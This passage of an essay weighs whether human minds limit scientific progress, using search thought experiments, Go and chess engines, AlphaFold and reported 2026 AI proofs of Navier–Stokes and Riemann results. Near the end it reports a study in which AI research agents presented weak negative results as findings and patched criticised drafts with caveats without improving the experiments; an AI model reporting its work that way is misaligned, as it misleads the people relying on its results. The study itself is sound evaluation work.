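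Time alone doesn't guarantee scientific progress. People with skeletons much like ours lived for at least 7,500 generations before anyone farmed. They had no writing and few people to talk to. The thought experiment assumes that such obstacles are gone, but a billion people who punished anyone with a new idea could still make no progress in a million years.

### Searching with and without clues

If a billion people each tried one possibility a second for a million years without resting, they would make about 3 × 10^22 trials, or roughly 2^75. Every yes-or-no choice in a problem doubles the number of possibilities, so a blind search, in which a wrong answer gives no hint about the right one, would use up all those trials on a problem with 75 such choices.

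Even a billion people working for a million years could solve only surprisingly small problems by trying every possibility. English text carries about one bit per character, so at one trial a second each, they could try every plausible sentence of about 75 characters, roughly one line of print, but not every plausible sentence of two lines. If each person had a computer that made a billion trials a second, they could handle sentences only about 30 characters longer.

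Most research has clues to guide it, and even small clues greatly shorten a search. Suppose a safe opens only when every switch on its door is in the correct position. On one model, nothing happens until all the switches are right. On another, the switches are in groups of ten, and the lock clicks whenever a group is correct. Each group has 1,024 settings, so a searcher who tries one a second can get through them all in about 17 minutes and move on to the next group. The table gives the time needed to try every setting at that rate.

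| Switches | A billion people, silent lock | One person, clicking lock |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18 minutes | 1.1 hours |
| 60 | 37 years | 1.7 hours |
| 80 | 38 million years | 2.3 hours |
| 100 | 40 trillion years | 2.8 hours |

More people help with problems that show when part of a solution is right, because they can work on different parts at once. They also help when only a complete solution can be checked, as long as there are few enough possibilities to search. When there are far too many, a billion people are hardly better than one.

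According to News India Times' *The AI Folks Don’t Seem to Understand Intelligence*, the Wright brothers tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, so they could get feedback on each one without building an aeroplane. Their rival Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful. But he relied on small models whose behaviour didn't carry over to the full-sized machine, which fell into the Potomac River.

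Good judgement can make up for missing clues. Suppose a silent lock has 100 switches, and the searchers have a hunch about each one. They first try the setting that matches all their hunches, then every setting that differs from it by one switch, then by two, and so on. If each hunch has a 75% chance of being right, independently of the others, a billion people would need about 11 million years for a better than even chance of opening the safe. If each hunch has a 90% chance, they would need less than six hours.

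These figures support Bostrom and Yudkowsky. A billion searchers with moderately better hunches would probably open the safe in an afternoon, while a billion with worse hunches probably wouldn't open it in a million years. Even one of the better guessers, working alone, would need only about 600,000 years. Egan and Deutsch can reply that people's hunches improve. A physics student guesses better about falling bodies than Aristotle did because she has learned better concepts, and the billion would keep improving theirs. The safe is also an artificial problem, since few questions in science have 100 independent parts and no partial answers.

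Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the AI company Baseten, makes a similar distinction. According to *我们距离RSI还有多远*, 张's Chinese summary of a discussion O'Neill took part in, he separates work towards a measurable goal from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the goal in advance. His example is the origin of GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT. DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games, while Alec Radford of OpenAI chose to have a model predict the next word in large amounts of text. O'Neill regards that choice as a flash of human intuition.

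In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, O'Neill questions the common belief that millions of AI researchers working in parallel, each only 0.1% better than the best human, would overcome every bottleneck. He thinks it depends on how far today's methods are from the best possible learner. A billion people might get stuck in the same way if they all kept improving the wrong method. But his own example suggests that having more researchers would help with this too, because there are only so many things to train a model on, and among a billion researchers somebody would surely have tried text.

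### How much fits into one career

A new researcher has to learn much of what others know before she can add to it. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. As the burden grows, people train for longer, specialise more narrowly and depend more on teams.

Over a million years, even a slow increase in the time it takes to train a researcher would end science if people had no way around it. Suppose a researcher finishes training at 30 and retires at 65. If new knowledge added one year of training every 25 years, then after 875 years people would finish training on the day they retired, and science would stop with 99.9% of the million years left.

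People usually get around the limit on what one person can know by specialising. Downes (2026), in *Measuring Science in Bits, Watts and Lifetimes*, summarises a paper by Jad Nohra, who argues that one person could know all of science until about 1750. After that, people divided science into disciplines, and Nohra thinks this limit has gradually slowed progress. The date can only be rough, but nobody today could master even all of chemistry.

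The billion humans could specialise much further than we do, with 1,000 people in each of a million fields. Ideas that combine fields would be harder to cover. A million fields make about 5 × 10^11 pairs, and over the whole period about 57 people could devote their careers to each pair. But there are about 1.7 × 10^17 sets of three, so only one set in roughly 5,800 would ever have its own expert. If a discovery required someone to know three particular fields well, the billion would probably miss it unless they had some reason to look there.

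They often would have a reason, since most combinations are plainly useless and a few are obviously promising. Specialists can also help one another. A biologist who needs a statistical method can describe her problem to a statistician without either of them learning the other's subject. But this works less well when nobody knows yet that there is a problem to describe. If a discovery depends on noticing that two facts belong together, and different people know each fact, the connection may be missed for centuries. A mind that knew all million fields would have an advantage here that a larger population wouldn't remove.

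### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes over 18 times the research staff it took in the early 1970s. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity, the progress each researcher produces, has fallen 41-fold. *The Eternal Complement* (2026), an essay by Hemanth Asirvatham and Elliott Mokski that appears in Chinese in 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI员工长文*, cites these figures from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors.

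In these figures, the growth rate is research effort multiplied by research productivity. Effort rose 23-fold while productivity fell 41-fold, leaving growth at 23/41, or about 56%, of its earlier rate. So the economy has kept growing mainly because it has employed many more researchers, which the billion couldn't do because their number is fixed.

The increasing amount of research needed for each advance would slow their progress but needn't stop it. Suppose chips have gone through 20 doublings since the early 1970s, and each took about 15% more research than the one before, which gives the 18-fold increase. A million times as much research as people have done so far would then be enough for about 95 more doublings. A flat chip would run out of atoms after fewer than 20 more. In this example, physical limits would stop the billion humans long before the growing need for research did, and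 would stop a greater mind at the same point.

The measure is open to dispute. Bloom's team counts every doubling as the same amount of progress, but the twentieth doubling adds about half a million times as many transistors as the first. Measured by transistors added, each researcher now achieves vastly more than one did in 1971. Percentages make more sense for living standards, because an extra $1,000 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. It is less clear why a physicist should have to produce the same percentage increase as her predecessors to count as equally productive.

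Mastroianni (2022), in *Ideas aren't getting harder to find and anyone who tells you otherwise*, rejects the broader claim that discoveries are getting harder to make, though he admits he has found it tempting. Fifty years ago, a psychologist could become famous by showing that people like their own team best, or that children copy others. Such findings may look easier than the ones still to be made only because we grew up knowing them. A *News India Times* column takes the opposite view and cites theoretical physics, where progress was rapid just after the quantum revolution and new knowledge then became harder to gain.

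If ideas are getting harder to find, that tells us little about human minds. The remaining problems may be harder for any mind, or universities and funding bodies may have become worse at choosing projects. Only the burden of knowledge, the growing amount researchers must learn before they can contribute, points to a specifically human limit, and Bloom's figures don't separate it from the other causes.

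### Writing, notation and shared work

Scientists could not sustain a million years of progress from memory alone, so they would need external records. If scientists in each of the 28,600 successive careers learned 99.9% of what their predecessors knew, and nobody recovered the rest, less than a trillionth of the original knowledge would survive. Written copies let later readers go back to the source.

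If everyone wrote one paper a year, there would be 10^15 papers by the end. Someone who read one an hour for 2,000 hours a year would see only one in every 500,000 of the new ones. A good index would help a great deal, because 50 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out a single paper from 10^15, but the reader would still have to know what to ask.

Better notation and better theories reduce the burden of knowledge. In 1865, James Clerk Maxwell set out his theory of electricity and magnetism in 20 equations. Oliver Heaviside later rewrote the core of it as the four that students now learn. Johannes Kepler spent years working out that Mars moves in an ellipse, which a student can now derive from Newton's laws in one lecture. Because students don't need to repeat the original work, the time they take to reach the frontier of research can grow much more slowly than the number of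 known facts. Nobody knows whether such compression could keep up with discovery for a million years.

Mathematicians have also proved theorems whose proofs are too long for one person to take in. The classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry in algebra, takes up more than 10,000 pages by about 100 authors. Few people, if any, have read all of it. Mathematicians can still build on one another's work, because a theorem with a 200-page proof may take only two lines to state. Engineers divide up the design of an airliner in a similar way, since the people who design the wing need to know the engine's weight and thrust but not how its fuel pump works.

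Computers extend what humans can prove. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases and proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians understand why checking those cases is sufficient, but they rely on the computer to check them. Rees would call this computing without comprehending. But if a theorem is true only because of 2,000 separate facts, a greater mind may find nothing more in it to comprehend.

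All these methods depend on breaking an idea into parts with simple connections between them, so Striepe's objection to Egan's notebook applies to civilisations as well as individuals. An idea whose parts make sense only together would have to fit in one person's mind, and having a billion people would not increase how much one mind can hold.

### Experiments and waiting

Some limits on science have nothing to do with thought. A column in News India Times points out that finding a cure for cancer requires experiments on living systems, which take years to respond however clever the researcher is. It also cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's calculation that Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion, while the factories that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%.

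Cost is a poor guide to importance, because the factories would have been pointless without the physics. Better ideas can also reduce the physical work needed. Modern centrifuges enrich uranium with about a fiftieth of the electricity that the wartime method of gaseous diffusion used.

Asirvatham and Mokski use telescopes to illustrate the point. Galileo needed two lenses and a tube, whereas the James Webb Space Telescope cost $10 billion and involved more than 300 organisations from 14 countries. In one possible future they describe, a "depth" civilisation uses reasoning and simulation to learn more from fewer experiments. In the other, a "breadth" civilisation has to keep building more laboratories, factories and power stations because nature is too complicated to work out in advance.

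Thought and experiment can partly replace each other. Suppose a lamp is on whenever an odd number of its 500 switches are up. A person who only watches others set the switches sees no pattern, however many examples she collects. If she can flip them herself, she soon notices that every flip turns the lamp on or off. This easy experiment lets her find the rule without a brilliant guess, so a civilisation of ordinary minds with good laboratories could overtake a greater mind that has none.

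Reasoning can't always replace observation. Patel suggests testing an AI by seeing how fast it could work out general relativity using only what had been written by 1700. By then, people knew that all bodies fall at the same rate and that light takes time to travel. They could also have invented the geometry of curved space, which requires no observations. But much of the early evidence for the theory came from Mercury, whose orbit turns 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's laws predict. That is about a fortieth of the width of the full Moon, and Urbain Le Verrier identified a discrepancy only in 1859. Without new observations, a billion people in 1700 might have written down Einstein's equations, but they would have had little reason to prefer them to many others.

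Outside the library, they would only have had to keep watching Mercury. Waiting is a serious obstacle to a fast AI transforming science within a decade, but it hardly matters over a million years. The billion could run 20,000 medical trials of 50 years each, one after another. Political obstacles might fade too, since most regulations would probably not last that long. *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* quotes Ruxandra Teslo, who blames governance and other frictions for the small economic effect of recent AI.

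Other experiments would remain out of reach. To test some theories of quantum gravity directly, physicists would need particles with about 10^15 times the energy of those in the Large Hadron Collider. A collider that reached this energy with the same magnets would be a ring more than 2,000 light years round, compared with 27 kilometres for the existing one. Evidence can also vanish. For example, the chemical details of how life began on Earth may have left no trace. These limits would also hold back a superintelligence, so they are not evidence that human reasoning is far from the maximum.

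### Where human cognition sets the limit

Evolved cognition severely limits what one person can discover, because careers are short and no one can learn most of science. It also slows a civilisation's progress, because people have to train for decades, read slowly and share their results through speech and writing. Whether it limits what a civilisation could eventually know is much less certain. The best candidates for such a limit are discoveries that require a long leap without clues, or that require someone to hold many things in mind at once.

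Einstein reached general relativity in steps, though it looks like a leap of this kind. In 1907 he realised that a person in free fall doesn't feel her own weight. By 1912 he was thinking of gravity as curved geometry. In 1913 he and Marcel Grossmann published equations that turned out to be wrong. Einstein and Michele Besso calculated that these equations gave Mercury's orbit an extra turn of only 18 arcseconds a century. The equations he found in 1915 gave 43. He learned something from each failure, as one does from a click on the safe. A less gifted group with more time might have followed the same route.

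Most of the great discoveries we know about seem to have had stepping stones like these, which favours Egan and Deutsch. But the sample is biased, because people could only make discoveries within their reach. If some important truths have no stepping stones that a human could find, they would be missing from our history of science, and a billion humans might still not have found them after a million years.

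## What machines that outperform humans show about human limits

In some fields, machines now outperform every human and find things people had missed, which partly corrects for the bias in the history of human discoveries. The size of their lead shows how far human performance fell below what is achievable. Whether people can understand what the machines found is evidence about the reach of human reasoning.

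### How far the best players are from perfect play

Chess players have ratings on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two ratings. A player whose rating is d points below her opponent's should score, on average:

expected score per game = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player, has a rating of about 2,840. Stockfish, a free chess program, has a rating of about 3,650 on a well-known list of programs. If the two ratings were on the same scale, Carlsen would score about one point in every 107 games, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. He might do that by drawing two games and losing 105. But the gap of 810 points is only a rough guide, because his rating comes from games against people and Stockfish's from games against other programs, and the two groups almost never meet in serious play.

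The gap in Go seems to be larger. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. At those ratings, the best human would win about one game in 1,600. AlphaGo Zero's developers could measure its rating only against other programs, because people would have lost every game.

The Elo scale has no fixed top, so it can't show how far anyone is from perfect play. But perfect play is known for chess positions with up to seven pieces, because programmers have worked backwards from every possible checkmate to build databases of the best moves. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson used an early database to test Walter Browne, a United States champion, on the ending of king and queen against king and rook. Perfect play would have won in 31 moves, but Browne couldn't win in 50. He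 studied the ending for a couple of weeks, tried again from a similar position, and won on the fiftieth move. Even with only four pieces on the board, a champion's play was far from perfect, though it improved quickly with study.

Some longer chess endings seem to be beyond any human. In some endings with seven pieces, the winning side needs more than 500 perfect moves. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said of a shorter ending of this type that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned the game yesterday. These endings may be the clearest example of a computer result that no human can understand. But they were solved by exhaustive calculation, so there may be nothing more in them for a greater mind to understand, as with the four-colour proof.

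Nobody can build such a database for all of chess, which has more than 10^40 possible positions. The best programs draw most of their games against one another from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers often make them start from unbalanced ones. The frequent draws suggest that perfect play leads to a draw and that the programs rarely make a losing mistake. If so, even a perfect player would seldom beat them.

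Go programs kept improving after they surpassed the best human players. After losing 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017, Ke Jie, then the world's top player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later, AlphaGo Zero beat that version 89–11, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. This score corresponds to a gap of about 360 Elo points, so the program that beat Ke Jie was still far from perfect.

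Later programs also had surprising weaknesses. In 2022, researchers trained a program to find ways to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and its games revealed that KataGo misjudged certain large groups of stones that formed a ring. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, learned to exploit this weakness and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

On performance, this evidence favours Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Centuries of serious study had left the best Go players far below what was possible. The evidence also supports LeCun's claim that people are poorly equipped for such games. It doesn't count against Chollet, who never denied that machines could perform better. AlphaGo Zero played about 29 million games against itself to reach its rating, and a person playing ten games a day would need nearly 8,000 years to play as many.

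### What Go players learned from the programs

In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that, by its own estimate, a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. Human players have learned from studying such moves, which suggests that people can understand them.

Professional Go players gained a good deal from superhuman programs. Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to estimate the chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen, and compared the two. The quality of human moves rose after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves tended to be better.

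Many other things changed in those years, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes another study by Shin's team, in which Go players in the Korean army served as a natural comparison group. They had no access to the new programs and didn't improve significantly, while players who had access did. The paper also reports that Choi and colleagues found quality of play was fairly stable until a free program of this type came out in 2017. It then rose by about two percentage points and levelled off in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

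These studies judge people by how well they agree with a program, so a player who memorised the program's openings would seem to have improved even if she didn't understand them. New moves are better evidence of understanding than copied ones, but a move that appears in no earlier recorded game may still have come from the player's computer. Improvement may have levelled off because players had absorbed everything they could, or only everything they could learn without better teaching.

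*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* has a result that fits Egan's view better. Researchers replayed 300 years of human games and found that people's moves had increasingly matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero. The agreement rose steeply after 2017, but it had been rising slowly long before, as one would expect if the machine differed from human players mainly in speed.

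### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether people can understand what a machine has learned. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero, learned chess from the rules alone. The researchers wanted to find ideas in it that human players lacked and teach them to some of the best players in the world.

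AlphaZero represents each position as thousands of numbers. The researchers compared a line of play it preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for a small set of weights on those numbers that gave the preferred line a higher score at every step. Each set they found was a candidate "concept", something the preferred line had more of than the rejected ones.

Most candidates were useless, so the researchers filtered them in two steps. They first taught each concept to an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions involving it, and kept the concept only if examples helped the student with new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because positions from human games could express those concepts as well as positions from AlphaZero's own games could. About 175 of every 10,000 candidates would survive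 both steps.

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
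| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

One puzzle shows what they had to learn. White can put a bishop on a good square immediately, as the grandmaster who saw the puzzle chose to do. AlphaZero instead attacks with the bishop first, lets Black push a pawn to drive it away, and then retreats to that square. This takes White an extra move, but Black's pawn move weakens the king's defences. AlphaZero can later give up its queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its original square. Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, but combining it with a queen sacrifice that helps only in the long run was new.

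A reader who barely knows the rules can follow this explanation, and this supports Egan's view that people could understand a greater mind if it were willing to teach them. The experiment is weaker support because it had no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles. The grandmasters may only have learned to look for strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, and the final puzzles may also have been easier than the earlier ones.

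The researchers kept only concepts that a program could learn from a few examples, which removed many of the concepts people would have found hardest before the champions were tested. Even then, the champions missed more than half of the final puzzles. The result shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but it can't show that they could learn all of them.

### Two great problems in one autumn

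Board games are narrow tasks with fixed rules, and people didn't evolve to play them. Mathematics is a better test because it is the most abstract reasoning humans do. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that one of the company's internal systems had solved a problem that had been open for about 90 years. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's proof shows that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, at which point the equations stop giving a sensible answer.

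According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), some 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens. To match that output, each of the billion scientists in the previous section would write only about 100 words.

People were already close to solving this problem. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone had expected it to be the next of the great problems to be solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were working towards a solution with AI tools, and Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it has admitted. OpenAI denies using their work. If Buckmaster is right, the result is weaker evidence of what the system could find by itself, but either way people could probably have found the answer.

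In October, OpenAI released hundreds more results at once. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 of them, while other reports counted 722 manuscripts. Many came with computer-checked proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

Then, on 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard formula estimates about 78,628, which is 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error in the estimate for primes up to x is never more than (√x × ln x) / (8π) when x is above 2,657. For x = 1,000,000, this limit is about 550.

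Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, rather than as an ordinary paper. By the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had certified it. Community members had compiled the code dozens of times, used two independent tools to confirm that it proved the right statement, and run the proof through several checking programs by different developers. The proof could still be wrong only if all of these programs shared a flaw.

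### Whether mathematicians can follow the proofs

The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told NPR that it had been very hard to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Others complained that its 166 pages don't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge admitted he wasn't yet an expert in the parts of the Riemann proof that Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

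Calegari also borrowed a colleague's image of a library of every possible book, and said that Alpöge had taken the right one off the shelf. The hard part of using such a library is recognising the right book. Lean can do this for proofs, but no program can yet certify that a proof has made anybody understand why a theorem is true.

Much of the difficulty so far comes from bad writing. Alpöge has said his code is "full of garbage". Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that five days after his announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut it to about 76,000 lines. At a minute per line and 2,000 hours a year, a mathematician would need about 142 years to read the original but less than eight months to read the short version. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted a 265-page account of the ideas for human readers, also with help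 from AI, though several steps are still missing.

As of December 2026, no journal had published a complete human-readable account of the proof, and International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Maynard as saying that nobody fully understands it. It is much too early to treat this as evidence of closure, because mathematicians have taken years to absorb difficult proofs by other people and have had this one for only a few weeks. But if they still don't understand it after many years, that could count against Deutsch, since the answer is correct, the machine can help to explain it, and mathematicians badly want to understand it.

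### Whether the ideas are new in kind

A proof might be hard to follow because it is long or because it depends on ideas no human would have had. Alpöge's account, much of which thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives some idea of which applies here.

In the 1940s, André Weil proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov later found a simpler proof, and Alpöge calls the new argument a descendant of it. Stepanov's proof uses multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial has the same root. For example, (x − 3)² has the root 3 twice. Differentiating reveals the repeated root, because the derivative, 2(x − 3), is also zero when x is 3. But there is no obvious way to differentiate the number 12, so nobody knew how to extend the argument to whole numbers.

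Alpöge says he chose the approach, which combined two ideas that had worked in a simplified problem. It suggested imitating multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts", an established technique for turning one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts to study the primes up to X, which would mean 1,000 in a row for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, but also wondered what else the length could have been.

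On this account, Claude used ideas from human mathematics, and a human pointed it in the right direction. Claude combined those ideas in ways that Alpöge hadn't thought of, and drew on more of mathematics than he knew. This fits Wolfram's prediction that a greater mind would gain a lot from knowing many fields at once. Egan would expect it too, since people can understand a surprising step that looks natural afterwards. However, the evidence is thin because it comes from one participant who hasn't yet mastered the whole argument.

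People may also have been able to prove the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working for months on a proof of more than 900 pages, written without AI. He says it is far from ready and has many problems. If he or others can repair it, it will show that humans could have proved the hypothesis unaided.

Yudkowsky reacted with alarm. People had named a proof of the hypothesis more often than any other result as a sign of dangerously advanced AI, and he thinks that methods good enough to prove it should work on anything with a definite test. People had also judged the difficulty poorly. According to Understanding AI, expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year, and Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050.

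### Predicting without explaining

Unlike a proof, an AlphaFold prediction of a protein's shape comes without steps that somebody could examine. A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, but measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years.

Researchers can check the predictions because laboratories keep measuring the shapes of new proteins. In a contest held every two years, the organisers give out the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have found but not yet published. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold's second version typically placed the atoms of a protein's backbone within about one ångström of their measured positions, which is less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entry's typical error was nearly three times as large.

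Nobody can follow how AlphaFold gets from a protein's sequence to its shape. The program has about 93 million adjustable numbers, and biologists can't say what rule any of them represents. But they understand the kind of evidence it uses. If two distant parts of the chain touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one is often accompanied by a matching mutation in the other, so comparing related proteins gives clues about which parts are neighbours. Biologists discovered this before AlphaFold existed. The program is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives.

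Towell would take AlphaFold as proof that some patterns are too big for a human mind, and it is strong evidence about what people can notice. Deutsch has a good reply, which is that AlphaFold doesn't explain anything. It predicts a protein's final shape but not how the chain gets there, and an oracle of this kind is no rival to a universal explainer. Protein folding may have a compact theory that people have missed, or it may depend on so many small facts that AlphaFold's 93 million parameters are close to the shortest possible description. Nobody can yet tell which. Only a compact theory would give a greater mind something to understand that we don't.

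The same problem will be harder in other fields. According to Hindustan Times, medicine and materials science have nothing like Lean, so no software can confirm an answer that nobody can explain.

### What the machines owe to people

Most of these systems learned from human work. AlphaFold trained on roughly 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had measured over half a century. The language models behind the proofs were trained on much of the published mathematics, and the Riemann code builds on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems written largely by volunteers. So these successes don't show that a machine could have built mathematics by itself, as humans did.

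This objection has limits. Human mathematicians also learn from their predecessors, and nobody concludes that they can't go beyond them. The objection also doesn't apply to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which started from the rules alone and still surpassed every human player. But they had perfectly reliable feedback, since the rules of a game determine who has won. Lean provides the same kind of feedback for proofs. The systems have done best where success can be checked quickly and reliably.

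Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied what happens without such a referee. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credit for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, and the people who wrote the original paper then reviewed it.

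They rejected both. One agent's paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other's scored 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help and proposed research directions much like those the human researchers had chosen. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, never fundamentally changed course, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When automatic reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of running better experiments.

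The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Reviews at these conferences are also unreliable. When one conference ran its selection twice, about half of the papers accepted the first time would have been rejected the second time. But the agents' own automatic reviewers also never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. When GPT-5.6 Sol, another company's model, was run on one of the questions, it failed in much the same ways. Two papers are still a very small sample.

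The results fit LeCun's view, since they suggest that these systems are specialized for problems with checkable answers. They also lend some support to Deutsch's, because the agents could carry out research but were bad at judging what would count as a good explanation. Neither can rely on the results for long, because the experiments used models that were already a generation old when Alpöge announced his proof, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat them with newer ones.
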